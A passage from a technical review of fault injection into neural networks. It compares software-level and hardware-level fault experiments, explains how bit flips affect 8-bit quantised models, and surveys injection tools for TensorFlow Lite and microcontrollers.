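The team recognised this problem and made a second comparison, in which they matched the bit error rates:

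1. For each stuck-at fault, they counted how often the stuck bit differed from the correct value.
2. They divided this count by the total number of times the program used the register. The result was never more than 10⁻⁵, or one error in 100,000 uses.
3. They chose ten rates within the measured range and flipped that fraction of the bits in the weights or layer outputs.
4. They compared the accuracy of the models at similar error rates.

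For the unprotected models, the accuracies at error rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ were:

| Model | No fault | Flips in weights | Flips in layer outputs | Stuck bits in functional units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.28% | 66.56% | 67.36% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.14% | 30.66% | 73.99% | 67.27% |
| LeNet-5 | 98.00% | 75.54% | 75.12% | 86.20% |

Application-level injection understated the damage to MobileNetV2 but overstated it for LeNet-5. For ResNet-18, the result depended on whether the bit flips were in the weights or the layer outputs. The table omits register faults because they never produced usable results at these rates. Esposito and colleagues explain that so many errors made the GPU hang or crash.

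Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because errors that occur at the same rate can differ in how much harm they do. A LeNet-5 with about 61,000 weights and biases contains about two million bits, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ means about 20 flips. If these land on random bits, there is a 47% chance that at least one hits the highest exponent bit. A stuck-at fault affects the same bit position every time. If such faults are spread evenly over 32 bit positions and both stuck values, only one in 64 holds the highest exponent bit at 1. Random flips will therefore often include a harmful one, while many stuck-at faults cause only small errors. This may explain why the application-level faults did more damage to LeNet-5.

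The DPU experiments also give a mixed picture. Averaged over the 14 networks, the outcomes were:

| Effect of the fault | DPU configuration | Weights in software | Layer outputs in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Changed scores but no predicted class | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Changed the class of up to 10% of images | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| Changed the class of more than 10% of images | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
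| Halt or crash | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Of all the faults injected, including those with no effect, 12.53% of configuration faults changed at least one prediction, compared with 49.73% of weight faults and 19.22% of faults in layer outputs. By this measure, application-level injection overstates the impact of faults. But Buccellato and colleagues conclude that it tends to underestimate the impact, because they focus on the faults that had some effect. Among those, 90% of configuration faults changed a prediction, compared with about 50% of weight faults and 25% of faults in layer outputs.

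The relevant figure depends on what the engineer needs to know. Many configuration bits don't control any active part of the circuit, so flipping them is harmless. Those bits belong in a failure-rate calculation, because radiation hits them too, but it makes sense to leave them out when estimating how much damage a fault does once it has an effect.

A quarter of the random flips in weights changed more than 10% of the predictions, which is surprisingly high given that only one bit in 32 can make a typical weight enormous. One possible reason is that most of these networks contain batch-normalisation layers, in which a single number can rescale a whole channel. If the injector chose every layer equally often, it would have hit these sensitive numbers disproportionately often.

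The two sides also differed in number format, since the TensorFlow model used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the DPU ran a version converted to 8-bit integers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the format from that of the injection level.

For transient faults on GPUs, the neutron-beam study gives clearer evidence that single bit flips understate the effects of hardware faults. For YOLOv3, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that single flips underestimated critical SDCs by a factor of 8.66 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 3.53 with 16-bit numbers. In matrix multiplication, a single flip always corrupted one output value, whereas most SDCs under the beam affected several values, sometimes in a line or a rectangular block. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, so a fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can corrupt results in all of its threads.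 Flipping one bit in a layer's output with TensorFI also corrupts only one value, so it has the same limitation.

The team then tried a mixture of four errors: a single flip, a random value in one thread, random values across a warp, and zeros across a warp. This mixture came close to the beam result. The factors of 8.66 and 3.53 compare the mixture, rather than the beam result, with single flips. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the team injected each type equally often, which may not match how often the types occur in nature. They also used only video frames in which the beam had already caused critical errors, so the injected faults may have looked more harmful than they would on ordinary frames.

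Single flips in memory are an even poorer model when the GPU has error-correcting memory, because the hardware repairs them. For an older version of YOLO, this memory reduced the total SDC rate by 21%, but the share of SDCs that were critical rose from 8% to 61%. It mostly removed errors that the network would have tolerated.

### Do the rankings change?

Esposito and colleagues conclude that instruction-level injection completely changes the ranking of protection methods, but their results are less clear than that. They tested Ranger, which corrects values outside a layer's valid range; Swap ReLU6, which uses an activation function capped at 6; and Adaptive Clipper, which limits the activations and also fine-tunes the weights. For ResNet-18, the accuracies were:

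| Fault and bit error rate | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in layer outputs, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 73.99% | 75.96% | 70.97% | 80.37% |
| Stuck bits in functional units, below 10⁻⁶ | 80.28% | 77.10% | 65.94% | 81.95% |
| Stuck bits in functional units, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |

At the higher error rate, the ranking reverses. Ranger is best against flips in layer outputs but worst against stuck bits, and Swap ReLU6 is the opposite. At the lower rate, however, Ranger is best against stuck bits and Swap ReLU6 is worst. The ranking therefore changes as much between two groups of hardware faults as between hardware and software faults. Swap ReLU6 was also more accurate at the higher error rate than at the lower one, which suggests that the accuracies depend heavily on which faults happened to fall into each group.

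For MobileNetV2 at the higher rate, Ranger ranks first, Swap ReLU6 second and Adaptive Clipper third, both for flips in layer outputs and for stuck bits in functional units. For flips in the weights, Swap ReLU6 ranks first and Ranger last. Application-level injection alone could therefore give two different rankings, depending on where the bits are flipped.

The paper is also inconsistent. In their results, Esposito and colleagues call Swap ReLU6 the best protection for MobileNetV2 at the application level and ineffective at the instruction level. In their conclusions, they name Adaptive Clipper as the best at the application level and Swap ReLU6 as the best at the instruction level. Their table also gives two fault-free accuracies for MobileNetV2 with Swap ReLU6, 82.46% and 72.80%. The second matches the ResNet-18 figure, so it may be a copying error. The experiment is good evidence that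 rankings depend on the fault model, but it doesn't establish that the level of injection is the cause.

The ranking of networks by robustness may also not hold on hardware. Buccellato and colleagues found that the effects of application-level faults varied greatly between the 14 networks, whereas configuration faults affected all of them similarly. A broken circuit may do so much damage that differences between the models hardly matter. Choosing the most robust network from application-level results might therefore give little protection against configuration faults, which the team describes as the main source of malfunctions in FPGA accelerators. The ranking could still be useful for faults in stored data, and the team plans to test whether application-level injection is accurate for those.

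### Where software and hardware agree

The best agreement comes from experiments on stored weights. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) report that their tool, Ares, is within 12% of real hardware. They validated it against a chip running a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. They lowered the voltage of the memory that held the weights until bits began to fail, and measured the bit error rate with counters on the chip. They then used Ares to flip random weight bits at that rate and compared the simulated classification error with the chip's.

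The 12% is the average difference between these two classification errors. It is probably a relative difference, so if the chip misclassified 10% of the digits, Ares would typically have predicted about 8.8% or 11.2%. The rate of bit flips in the weights came from the chip, so Ares only had to predict how they would affect accuracy. The result supports the way TensorFI 2 injects weight faults, because Ares also changes the weights of Keras models before they run. It doesn't support other uses of application-level injection, because no faults occurred in layer outputs, arithmetic circuits or control registers.

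Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment*, showed how much the measured fault model matters. They first exposed a memory chip to neutrons for about 45 hours and recorded single bit flips, stuck bits, and block errors that affected up to 2,048 memory addresses at once. Their emulator injected all three types into LeNet-5 at the measured rates, and they compared it with beam tests in which the same kind of chip held the network's weights and biases.

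With 32-bit floating-point weights, one of 17 completed runs in the beam gave faulty results. In the emulator, single bit flips at the measured rate caused faulty results in one run in 50. These counts are too small to show close numerical agreement, but the emulator did reproduce distinctive failures from the beam tests, such as a network whose outputs all became NaN or zero.

Injecting only single flips would have greatly understated the damage. At the measured rate, they lowered the emulated network's average accuracy from 99.30% to 99.29%, while the worst block errors lowered it to below 10%. A TensorFI user could write code to inject such errors, but would first need a measurement like this one to know the blocks' size and position.

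### How much time does software injection save?

The usual argument for application-level injection is that it is faster. Reagen and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 488 times for tools that alter GPU instructions, compared with at most 3.5 times for Ares.

Hardware tests aren't always much slower than software tests. Buccellato and colleagues needed about 10.5 seconds for each configuration fault and 2.8 seconds for each application-level fault. Reloading the FPGA took 9.4 of the 10.5 seconds, and the DPU ran the 500 images faster than the workstation did. At these rates, testing 5,000 faults in one network takes less than 15 hours on one board and about 4 hours in software.

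Newer simulators have further reduced the speed gap between RTL and software injection. Tonetto and colleagues simulate only the multiplier array at RTL and run everything else in software, so their RTL injection is on average only 6% slower than injection purely in software. Their method needs the array's RTL and doesn't cover faults in the rest of the chip.

Speed still matters for large models. Chai and colleagues' main experiments took about 1,750 GPU hours, even though their largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters. For one summarisation task, processing a single passage took trillions of machine instructions, so they couldn't test a full dataset.

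Bires and colleagues point out that engineers can use application-level injection before the accelerator or its RTL exists. *(WiP) LLTFI* (Chan, Agarwal and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes an intermediate option, a tool that injects faults into TensorFlow and PyTorch programs in LLVM's intermediate representation, which is a form of code between the source program and machine instructions. If a team already has the target board, a few thousand hardware injections may take only a night and can reveal crashes that TensorFI would miss.

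## What changes when the model uses 8-bit integers?

The TensorFI experiments used 32-bit floating-point numbers, but many phones, microcontrollers and accelerators run the finished model with 8-bit integers. This conversion, called quantisation, cuts the model's memory use to about a quarter and makes the arithmetic less demanding. It also prevents a single bit flip from making a weight enormous. However, a quantised model still contains some 32-bit numbers and scaling factors, and a single flip in one of those can corrupt a whole channel.

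### How an 8-bit layer computes

An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. To represent a real number such as 0.5, the model combines an integer q with a scale and a zero point:

real = scale × (q − zero point)

The scale is the step between neighbouring values, and the zero point is the integer that represents zero. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets these rules for convolutions in LiteRT, the new name for TensorFlow Lite:

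| Value | Integer | Zero point | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input or output | 8 bits, −128 to 127 | Anywhere from −128 to 127 | One for the whole tensor |
| Weight | 8 bits, −127 to 127 | 0 | One for each output channel |
| Bias | 32 bits | 0 | Input scale × weight scale |

The weights' zero point is always 0 because any other value would require an extra sum over the inputs for every prediction. The bias has the same scale as the product of an input integer and a weight integer so that the device can add it directly.

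A layer produces each output in four steps:

1. It subtracts the input's zero point from each 8-bit input and multiplies the result by the matching 8-bit weight.
2. It adds up the products and the bias in a 32-bit accumulator, because the sum can be far too large for 8 or even 16 bits.
3. It converts the sum to the output's units, which engineers call requantisation. It multiplies the sum by input scale × weight scale ÷ output scale, rounds the result to an integer and adds the output's zero point.
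4. It clamps the result, so anything above 127 becomes 127 and anything below −128 becomes −128.

Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.01, the inputs 0.02 and the outputs 0.05, and every zero point is 0. The bias scale is then 0.0002, and the requantisation multiplier is 0.0002 ÷ 0.05, or 0.004. One output depends on the inputs 2.0 and 0.5, the weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.2. As integers, these are 100 and 25, 50 and −20, and 1,000. The accumulator ends with

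100 × 50 + 25 × (−20) + 1,000 = 5,500

Multiplying by 0.004 gives 22, which stands for 22 × 0.05 = 1.1. Ordinary arithmetic with the real numbers gives the same answer.

### Flips in weights and accumulators

These integers use two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The weight 0.5 is stored as the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary.

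| Bit flipped in 50 | New integer | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 |
| 7 (the top bit) | −78 | −0.78 |
| 6 | 114 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 0 (the lowest bit) | 51 | 0.51 |

A single bit flip can change any weight in this channel by at most 128 × 0.01, or 1.28. In floating-point form, the worst flip turns the same weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. But an error of 1.28 can still be large compared with the correct weight. A weight of 0.02 is stored as the integer 2, and flipping its top bit gives −126, which represents −1.26.

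The accumulator has 32 bits, so a flip there can produce a much larger error, but clamping limits how much of it reaches the output. If the accumulator holds 5,500, flipping bit 30 adds 2³⁰ and gives 1,073,747,324, which represents about 215,000. Requantisation converts this to over four million, and clamping reduces it to 127, so the output is 6.35 instead of 1.1.

| Bit flipped in 5,500 | Output integer | Output value |
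|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 1.10 |
| Any from 0 to 6 | 22 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 23 | 1.15 |
| 14 | 88 | 4.40 |
| Any from 15 to 30 | 127 | 6.35 |
| 31 (the sign) | −128 | −6.40 |

In this example, flipping any of the seven lowest bits has no effect because rounding removes the error. Flipping any bit from 15 to 30 gives 127 because of the clamp, so half of the 32 possible flips have the same effect. The clamp limits the error, but the error can still be harmful. If 127 is the score of a class, the model will probably predict that class.

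### The 32-bit biases

A fault in an accumulator affects one output, but a fault in a bias affects a whole channel, because the layer uses the same bias at every position. If bit 30 of the bias in the example flips from 0 to 1, every output in the channel becomes 127, and this continues in later predictions until something rewrites the bias.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, measured how bit flips affect a network that labels every pixel of a road scene as road, vegetation, sky and so on. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, the network had 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. They used the modified TensorFI 2 that jonGuti13 published to flip one bit at a time, and counted the pixels whose label changed in ten test images.

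Flips in the weights had very little effect, except in the first layer. Flips in the biases did serious damage from about bit 16 upwards, caused very few errors below bit 13 and none below bit 9. The pattern resembles the one in the accumulator table, where rounding hides flips in the low bits and flips in the high bits all do similar damage. The exact boundaries depend on each layer's scales.

The last layer has one bias for each of the six classes, so the team could predict the damage from a bit flip. Flipping any one of bits 17 to 30 in a bias makes the model assign its class to every pixel if the bias is positive, or to none if it is negative. From the share of pixels in each class, the team calculated that such a flip would change 37.06% of the labels on average. A weighted average of their measurements gave 37.64%.

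In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) found the same weak spot by flipping each bit of three small TensorFlow Lite models in turn. Almost all flips barely changed the accuracy, but one flip in a few short stretches of a model's data could make the classifier worse than random guessing. Those stretches held the parameters with more than 8 bits, such as the biases.

An attacker who knows where the biases are can therefore do a lot of damage without knowing their values. Abumandour flipped random bits in the biases of DenseNet121, an image classifier, and reduced its accuracy from 85% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. This took about a dozen flips in a model of more than 58 million bits. The thesis gives 14 flips in one place and an average of 10 in another. Faults spread randomly across the whole model would do this much damage much less often,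 because few would land in the biases.

Because these parameters take up so little memory, protecting them adds little overhead. Abumandour kept three copies of each and took a majority vote before using them. Across the tested models, this increased model size by 3.7% on average and 8.2% at most, and running time by 0.3%.

### Scales and requantisation multipliers

Clamping gives much less protection when the fault is in a scale, because every output that uses the scale is wrong. Devices often avoid floating-point arithmetic by storing the requantisation multiplier as two integers. *Int8 Affine Quantization*, the documentation of an open-source library, describes these as a 31-bit fraction and a shift that divides the result by a power of two.

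In the example, 0.004 is 0.512 ÷ 2⁷, so the fraction is 0.512 and the shift is 7. If the bit worth 4 flips in the shift, 7 becomes 3 and every output in the channel becomes 16 times as large before clamping. The correct output of 1.1 is then clamped to 6.35, as is every other output above about 0.4. If the highest bit of the fraction flips instead, 0.512 becomes 0.012. An output of 6.35 then shrinks to 0.15, and the channel's other outputs also move close to zero. With one multiplier for the whole layer, the same flips would affect every channel.

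*One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) describes a similar case where the hardware divides by an 8-bit scaling factor. Flipping the top bit changes the factor from 134 to 6, so the results become about 22 times too large and most hit the limits of the 8-bit range. Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of one layer's factor at a time in ResNet-18, which normally classifies 72.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. For more than half of the layers, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. In ResNet-50, 35% of the flips reduced accuracy to that level.

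These are worst cases, because Gongye and Fei chose both the parameter and the bit. They plot 17 scaling factors for ResNet-18, totaling 136 bits. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits, so a random flip in memory would hit one of those factors roughly once in 700,000 times. The risk is greater if an attacker can choose the bit, or if the chip holds the factor in a vulnerable register while it computes a whole layer.

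CPU software often stores the scale factors for 8-bit weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A model with 8-bit weights can therefore still have a few parameters that could become enormous if one exponent bit flips.

Gongye and Fei also flipped each bit of a small digit classifier in the form that runs on AMD's DPU. About 21% of the flips crashed the program, locked up the system or severely reduced accuracy. Only 0.33% of the flips in weights and biases did so. Most of the dangerous bits were in instructions, which include the scaling factors, and in tables that describe the file. The 21% would probably be lower for a large model, because weights made up little of this 5.8 KB one. A second model gave a similar figure, but it was also tiny, at 10.1 KB.

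### Are quantised models more robust?

Good evidence supports the common belief that quantised models are more robust to random flips in stored weights. Abumandour tested six floating-point models and looked for parameters in which flipping a single bit could reduce accuracy by at least a tenth of its original value. Between 9.6% and 65% of the tested parameters had such a bit. In the quantised models, these bits were mostly in the short stretches of high-precision parameters.

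In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared how a physical fault affects models stored in different number formats. They loaded 4 MB of a model's weights into a memory chip, sent one electromagnetic pulse through a probe just above it, read the weights back and ran the damaged model on a GPU. At the chosen probe position, a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes, which is much more damage than a single bit flip. They repeated this on different segments of four image classifiers in four formats, and measured accuracy on 4,096 ImageNet photographs.

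| Model and format | No fault | First segment hit | Middle segment hit | Last segment hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
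| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |

With 32-bit floating-point weights, every model dropped to about the level of random guessing wherever the pulse hit. The 8-bit models sometimes survived, but never when the pulse hit the first segment. VGG-11's size probably helped, because 4 MB is a much smaller share of its weights than of the ResNets' weights.

Integers do better partly because of the particular errors in this chip. The pulse often set bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. A 32-bit floating-point weight made up of such bytes is either NaN or close to the largest possible number. In 8-bit two's complement, the same bytes mean −1 and −2, which are almost zero, so this pattern is among the mildest for integers but about the worst possible for floating-point weights. A pulse that set bytes to 10000000, or −128, would be a harder test for integers. The experiment also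 leaves out faults in the arithmetic, since the GPU that ran the models was never exposed to the pulse.

A permanent fault in the arithmetic can ruin an 8-bit model. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices* by simulating the logic gates of the integer multiplier in a small processor. They held one wire at 0 or 1 while four image classifiers ran on it. Across 1,174 such faults, the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 72.7 percentage points, and MobileNet's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 17.9%. Almost every fault either did little harm or reduced the classifier to random guessing.

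This split probably occurs because the processor uses the same multiplier for every multiplication in a convolution. If bit 20 of the multiplier's result is stuck at 1, for example, every positive product increases by about a million, and the sums far exceed the 8-bit range. Clamping limits each output, but all of them are still wrong. A fault that affects only the lowest bit does much less harm.

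Porsia and colleagues conclude that quantised networks may be less robust than researchers thought. They did not test floating-point versions, however, so they have not established that quantisation made the models more fragile. Their result does show that evidence from flipping bits in the weights doesn't extend to a permanent fault in a circuit that the whole network shares.

Quantisation also affects how often faults occur. The road-scene network shrank from 119 MB to 30 MB, so radiation should hit its parameters about a quarter as often. At 20 FIT per megabit, the rate Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assume, the 8-bit parameters would have about 4,750 bit flips in a billion hours, or one every 24 years. The paper gives about five flips an hour for the same model, which is too high by a factor of a million. This mistake doesn't affect the comparison between the two formats.

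Engineers often prune embedded models as well, and removing the least important weights can undo some of the benefit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of the network's parameters with hardly any loss of accuracy, but a flip in the pruned network was more likely to cause an error because fewer of the remaining parameters were redundant. The pruned network would also have far fewer flips because it is a hundred times smaller. Comparing how often the two versions fail therefore requires both the chance that a flip causes an error and the expected number of flips.

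### Why a floating-point injector gives the wrong picture

Fault-injection results from the original floating-point model may not apply to its 8-bit version. They exaggerate the effect of flipping the highest exponent bit, which no flip in an 8-bit integer can match, but may understate the effect of other flips. In floating-point form, flipping any other single bit changes a weight of 0.02 to a value between −0.02 and 0.32. In 8-bit form with a scale of 0.01, one of the eight possible bit flips changes the same weight to −1.26.

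Testing the floating-point version can also misidentify the most sensitive parts of the 8-bit model. In the floating-point version of the road-scene network, the most sensitive parameters were multipliers in the batch-normalisation layers. The 8-bit version has no such layers, because the conversion merged them into the convolutions' weights and biases. Flips in the biases did more damage in the second half of the floating-point network, but in the first half of the 8-bit one.

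Testing a model from quantisation-aware training doesn't solve the problem. This training prepares a model for conversion by rounding its weights to values that 8 bits can represent, but the software still calculates in floating point. The weight 0.5 remains a 32-bit floating-point number, so an ordinary injector can still make it enormous. If the rounding step comes after the injection, it will clamp the faulty weight to 1.27, but no single flip in the integer 50, which represents 0.5, could produce that value.

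A training-time model also lacks the finished program's integer accumulators and requantisation multipliers, and its biases may differ. According to Abumandour, PyTorch 2.3 leaves biases unquantised during quantisation-aware training, so a test at that stage would miss the behaviour of the 32-bit integer biases, which turned out to be the weak spot.

An injector for 8-bit models needs to do the following:

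- Flip bits in the integers that the device uses, with 8 bits for weights and layer outputs and 32 for biases and accumulators. To imitate random faults in memory, it should choose among bits rather than parameters, because a 32-bit bias is four times as likely to be hit as an 8-bit weight.
- Use two's complement and keep the result as it is. Flipping the top bit of a zero weight gives −128, which is outside the range that Google specifies for weights. If the injector corrected this to −127, it would change the fault.
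- Give access to biases, accumulators, zero points and scales. The scales should have the same form as on the device, such as a fraction and a shift.
- Use the same integer arithmetic for the golden run and the faulty run. Google's specification allows for small differences between implementations, which an experimenter could mistake for the effect of a fault.

### Injectors for quantised models

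Several existing injectors meet some of these requirements:

| Tool | Type of model | Where it flips bits |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TensorFI 2 | Converted TensorFlow Lite model | 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases |
| FKeras | QKeras model with small fixed-point numbers | Weights |
| MRFI | PyTorch model with simulated quantisation | Integer versions of weights and layer outputs |

The modified TensorFI 2 comes closest to a deployed TensorFlow model, because it changes the integers that the converter produced. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues left scales and zero points out of their experiments, partly because a model has so few of them. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of random memory faults, but it excludes the single points of failure that Gongye and Fei found.

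*MRFI* instead describes a tool that converts a floating-point tensor to integers, flips bits in them and converts the result back, so the rest of the PyTorch model can run as usual. The user can choose the quantisation method and its settings. The resulting bit flips in weights and layer outputs are realistic, but the tool, like TensorFI, can't corrupt an accumulator halfway through a convolution.

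SFI4NN is another framework for quantised networks. According to Breier and colleagues, its developers used random sampling to test an 8-bit image classifier and found that pruning made it more sensitive to faults. Adding redundant copies of selected parts of the network improved its resilience by about 96%.

FKeras is the most specialised tool for Keras. Weng, Meza and colleagues (*FKeras*, 2024) built it for very small networks that run entirely on one chip, such as one that compresses detector data at the Large Hadron Collider. That network must finish within 25 nanoseconds, in radiation about a thousand times as strong as in space. Designers train such networks with QKeras, an extension of Keras that lets them choose the number of bits for each layer. FKeras replaces QKeras layers with versions that can flip one or more bits of a weight.

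FKeras also ranks the weights, so that a campaign can test the most sensitive ones first. The ranking uses the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the network's error curves as the weights change. Weng and colleagues calculate a score for every weight at once:

score = λ₁(v₁ · θ)v₁ + λ₂(v₂ · θ)v₂ + … + λₖ(vₖ · θ)vₖ

θ is the list of all weights. Each v is a direction in which the error curves sharply, and its λ measures how sharply. A weight scores highly if it contributes a lot to these directions. FKeras first tests the top bit of every weight in order of score, then the second bit of every weight, and so on. This order is imperfect because the second bit of an important weight can matter more than the top bit of an unimportant one.

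The team checked the ranking by flipping every weight bit in three versions of the detector network and in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the medium version, which has 12,720 weight bits, the method had to test about 18% of the bits to find the most sensitive 1%. An earlier method, which runs a binary search within each weight, had to test about 41%.

Weng and colleagues call a bit sensitive if flipping it raises a detector network's average error at all, or changes the CIFAR-10 classifier's result on even one of the 8,313 test images it normally gets right. By this test, 100% of bits were sensitive in the smallest detector network, 63.5% in the medium one, 6.5% in the largest and 82.7% in the classifier. These figures are compatible with the finding that most flips in quantised weights are harmless, because the test is much stricter. In the medium detector network, flips of the top bit accounted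 for 71% of the total increase in error, so many of the other sensitive bits did very little damage.

These FKeras campaigns appear to have left out the biases, because the counts of weight bits match the networks' weights alone. This makes FKeras less informative about TensorFlow Lite models, where the 32-bit biases are the main concern. FKeras also doesn't corrupt layer outputs, because they last only one clock cycle in the detector chip, while a wrong weight can persist for up to four hours.

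Weng and colleagues found that a statistical sampling method that had worked well for floating-point models missed 76% of the sensitive bits in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Floating-point weights have only a few dangerous bit positions, so such a method can concentrate on those, but in small integers the damage is spread more evenly across positions. Random sampling is still a valid way to estimate an SDC rate, because the estimate doesn't require finding every sensitive bit.

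Anyone starting with FKeras should check which version of Keras it needs, because the tool builds on the original QKeras. The Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *QKerasV3* is a complete rewrite for Keras 3.

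## How can faults be injected into TensorFlow Lite and microcontroller programs?

TensorFI changes TensorFlow operators or Keras layers from Python. The program on a phone or microcontroller contains neither, so an engineer has to inject faults into the converted model file, the compiled code or the processor that runs it. Each method reproduces different faults, and flipping bits in the model's weights cannot reproduce some of the most damaging ones.

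Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in 2024. The old packages still work, but only LiteRT gets new features, according to Google. The microcontroller version, formerly TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM), is now LiteRT for Microcontrollers. Many tools still use the name TFLM, according to Google's *LiteRT converter for TensorFlow models*. Most research papers do too.

### From a Keras model to the device

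Consider a Keras layer that performs a convolution, adds biases and applies a ReLU. It goes through these stages on its way to a microcontroller:

| Stage | What happens | What TensorFI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The LiteRT converter writes the model to a compact .tflite file, usually with 8-bit weights | The Python operators and layers it hooks into |
| Merging | The converter combines the convolution, bias addition and ReLU into one operator | Separate addition and ReLU operators |
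| Accelerator compilation, if the chip has an accelerator | Another compiler turns groups of operators into accelerator commands | The match between a Keras layer and what runs |
| Building | A tool turns the file into a C array, which becomes part of the program | Weights it can overwrite between predictions |
| Running | A C++ interpreter, or generated C code, calls a compiled function for each operator | A point in Python where it can stop the model and change a tensor |

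TensorFI 1 can measure the SDC rate of additions and ReLUs separately, but the deployed model may contain no such operators, because LiteRT can merge them into others. Google's guide to operation fusion gives the example of convolution, bias addition and ReLU. The merged operator has to clamp its output to the 8-bit range anyway, so it applies the ReLU by raising the lower limit to the integer that represents zero. Keil, Arm's development-tools site, documents a function that takes the biases, the requantisation multipliers and the clamping limits in a single call.

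Many microcontrollers have no file system, so Google's *Build and convert models* recommends storing the model as a constant array in the program. The array normally sits in read-only program memory. Google says the interpreter's core fits in 16 KB on an Arm Cortex-M3 and that the interpreter needs no operating system. Some toolkits, such as the open-source library NNoM, instead turn the trained model into C code.

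Programmers call the compiled function for an operator a kernel, a different meaning from the convolution kernel, or filter, which is a set of weights. Google explains that LiteRT for Microcontrollers comes with reference kernels in plain C and C++, which a developer can replace with faster ones when building the program. CMSIS-NN, Arm's library for Cortex-M processors, supplies many of these faster kernels. The choice of code can also depend on a layer's shape. Open Se Cura's *Specialized int8 conv kernels* adds separate convolution code for certain numbers of channels and output widths, so two convolutions in the same model may run different instructions. Without faults, different kernels should produce the same results for the same layer, but the same register can hold different values at a given moment, so a bit flip there can have a different effect.

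Accelerators add another translation step. Arm's Vela compiler prepares models for the Ethos-U family, small accelerators that work beside a Cortex-M processor. It replaces the operators the accelerator supports with a custom operator containing a list of commands and compressed weights, while the rest still run on the processor. On phones, LiteRT's newer CompiledModel interface can prepare the same file for a CPU, a GPU or a neural accelerator. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) announced in *LiteRT* that its acceleration features had moved beyond preview. An injector that changes only CPU kernels will miss any layer that runs elsewhere.

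### What each method reaches

| Method | What it can corrupt | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the model file | Stored weights, biases and scales | Layer outputs, accumulators, registers |
| Wrap or replace a kernel | An operator's inputs and outputs and, in a rewritten kernel, its products and accumulators | Wrong addresses, loop errors, faults in the interpreter |
| Split the model at a tensor | Outputs that pass from one operator to the next | Everything inside an operator |
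| Use a debugger or processor simulator | Memory and the registers that instructions can use, including those with addresses and counters | Circuits and registers that instructions cannot access |
| Simulate the circuit | Any wire or register in the simulated part | Faults in parts outside the simulation |

### Editing the model file

Editing the model file is the easiest way to start, and jonGuti13's version of TensorFI 2 does this for weights and biases. The engineer flips a bit in a copy of the file, runs the copy on a PC with LiteRT's interpreter, and compares its results with the original's. Testing on the microcontroller would require writing a new program to the chip for each fault, unless the model is in RAM.

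The tool must flip bits only in the stored numbers, because the file also contains tables that describe the model's structure. A wrong byte in one of these tables may prevent the model from loading. That can be a real failure, but an experimenter should count it separately from a wrong weight.

The .tflite file stores scales as floating-point numbers, but the reference convolution kernel receives an integer multiplier and a shift for each channel, as Konegen's copy in *MNIST_example* shows. The program calculates these integers when it starts. Flipping a bit in the stored scale therefore imitates a fault in program memory, but not a fault in the calculated multiplier in RAM.

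With an Ethos-U accelerator, the engineer also has to choose whether to edit the file before or after Vela compresses the weights. Flipping a bit before compression changes one weight. Vela uses variable-length codes, so flipping a bit in the compressed data can also make the chip decode the following weights incorrectly.

### Wrapping a kernel

An engineer can inject faults into a LiteRT for Microcontrollers program by registering a faulty kernel, without changing the model file. A kernel normally consists of three functions, which set up its data, prepare constants before the first prediction, and compute the result. Mangum shows how the code for addition registers all three together. The interpreter looks up the registered kernel for each operator in the model. A TFLM design note republished by Ac6 shows that developers can choose which version to register, such as one that handles only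 8-bit data.

For one 8-bit convolution, the faulty kernel could work like this:

```
faulty_conv(input, weights, bias, multiplier, shift, fault):
    for each output position p:
        for each output channel c:
            acc = 0
            for each step k in the filter:
                a = input[p, k] - input_zero_point
                acc = acc + mul(a, weights[c, k])
                if fault is in the accumulator at (p, c, k):
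                    flip bit fault.bit of acc
            acc = acc + bias[c]
            y = requantise(acc, multiplier[c], shift[c])
            y = clamp(y + output_zero_point, lower, upper)
            if fault is in the output at (p, c):
                flip bit fault.bit of y
            output[p, c] = y
```

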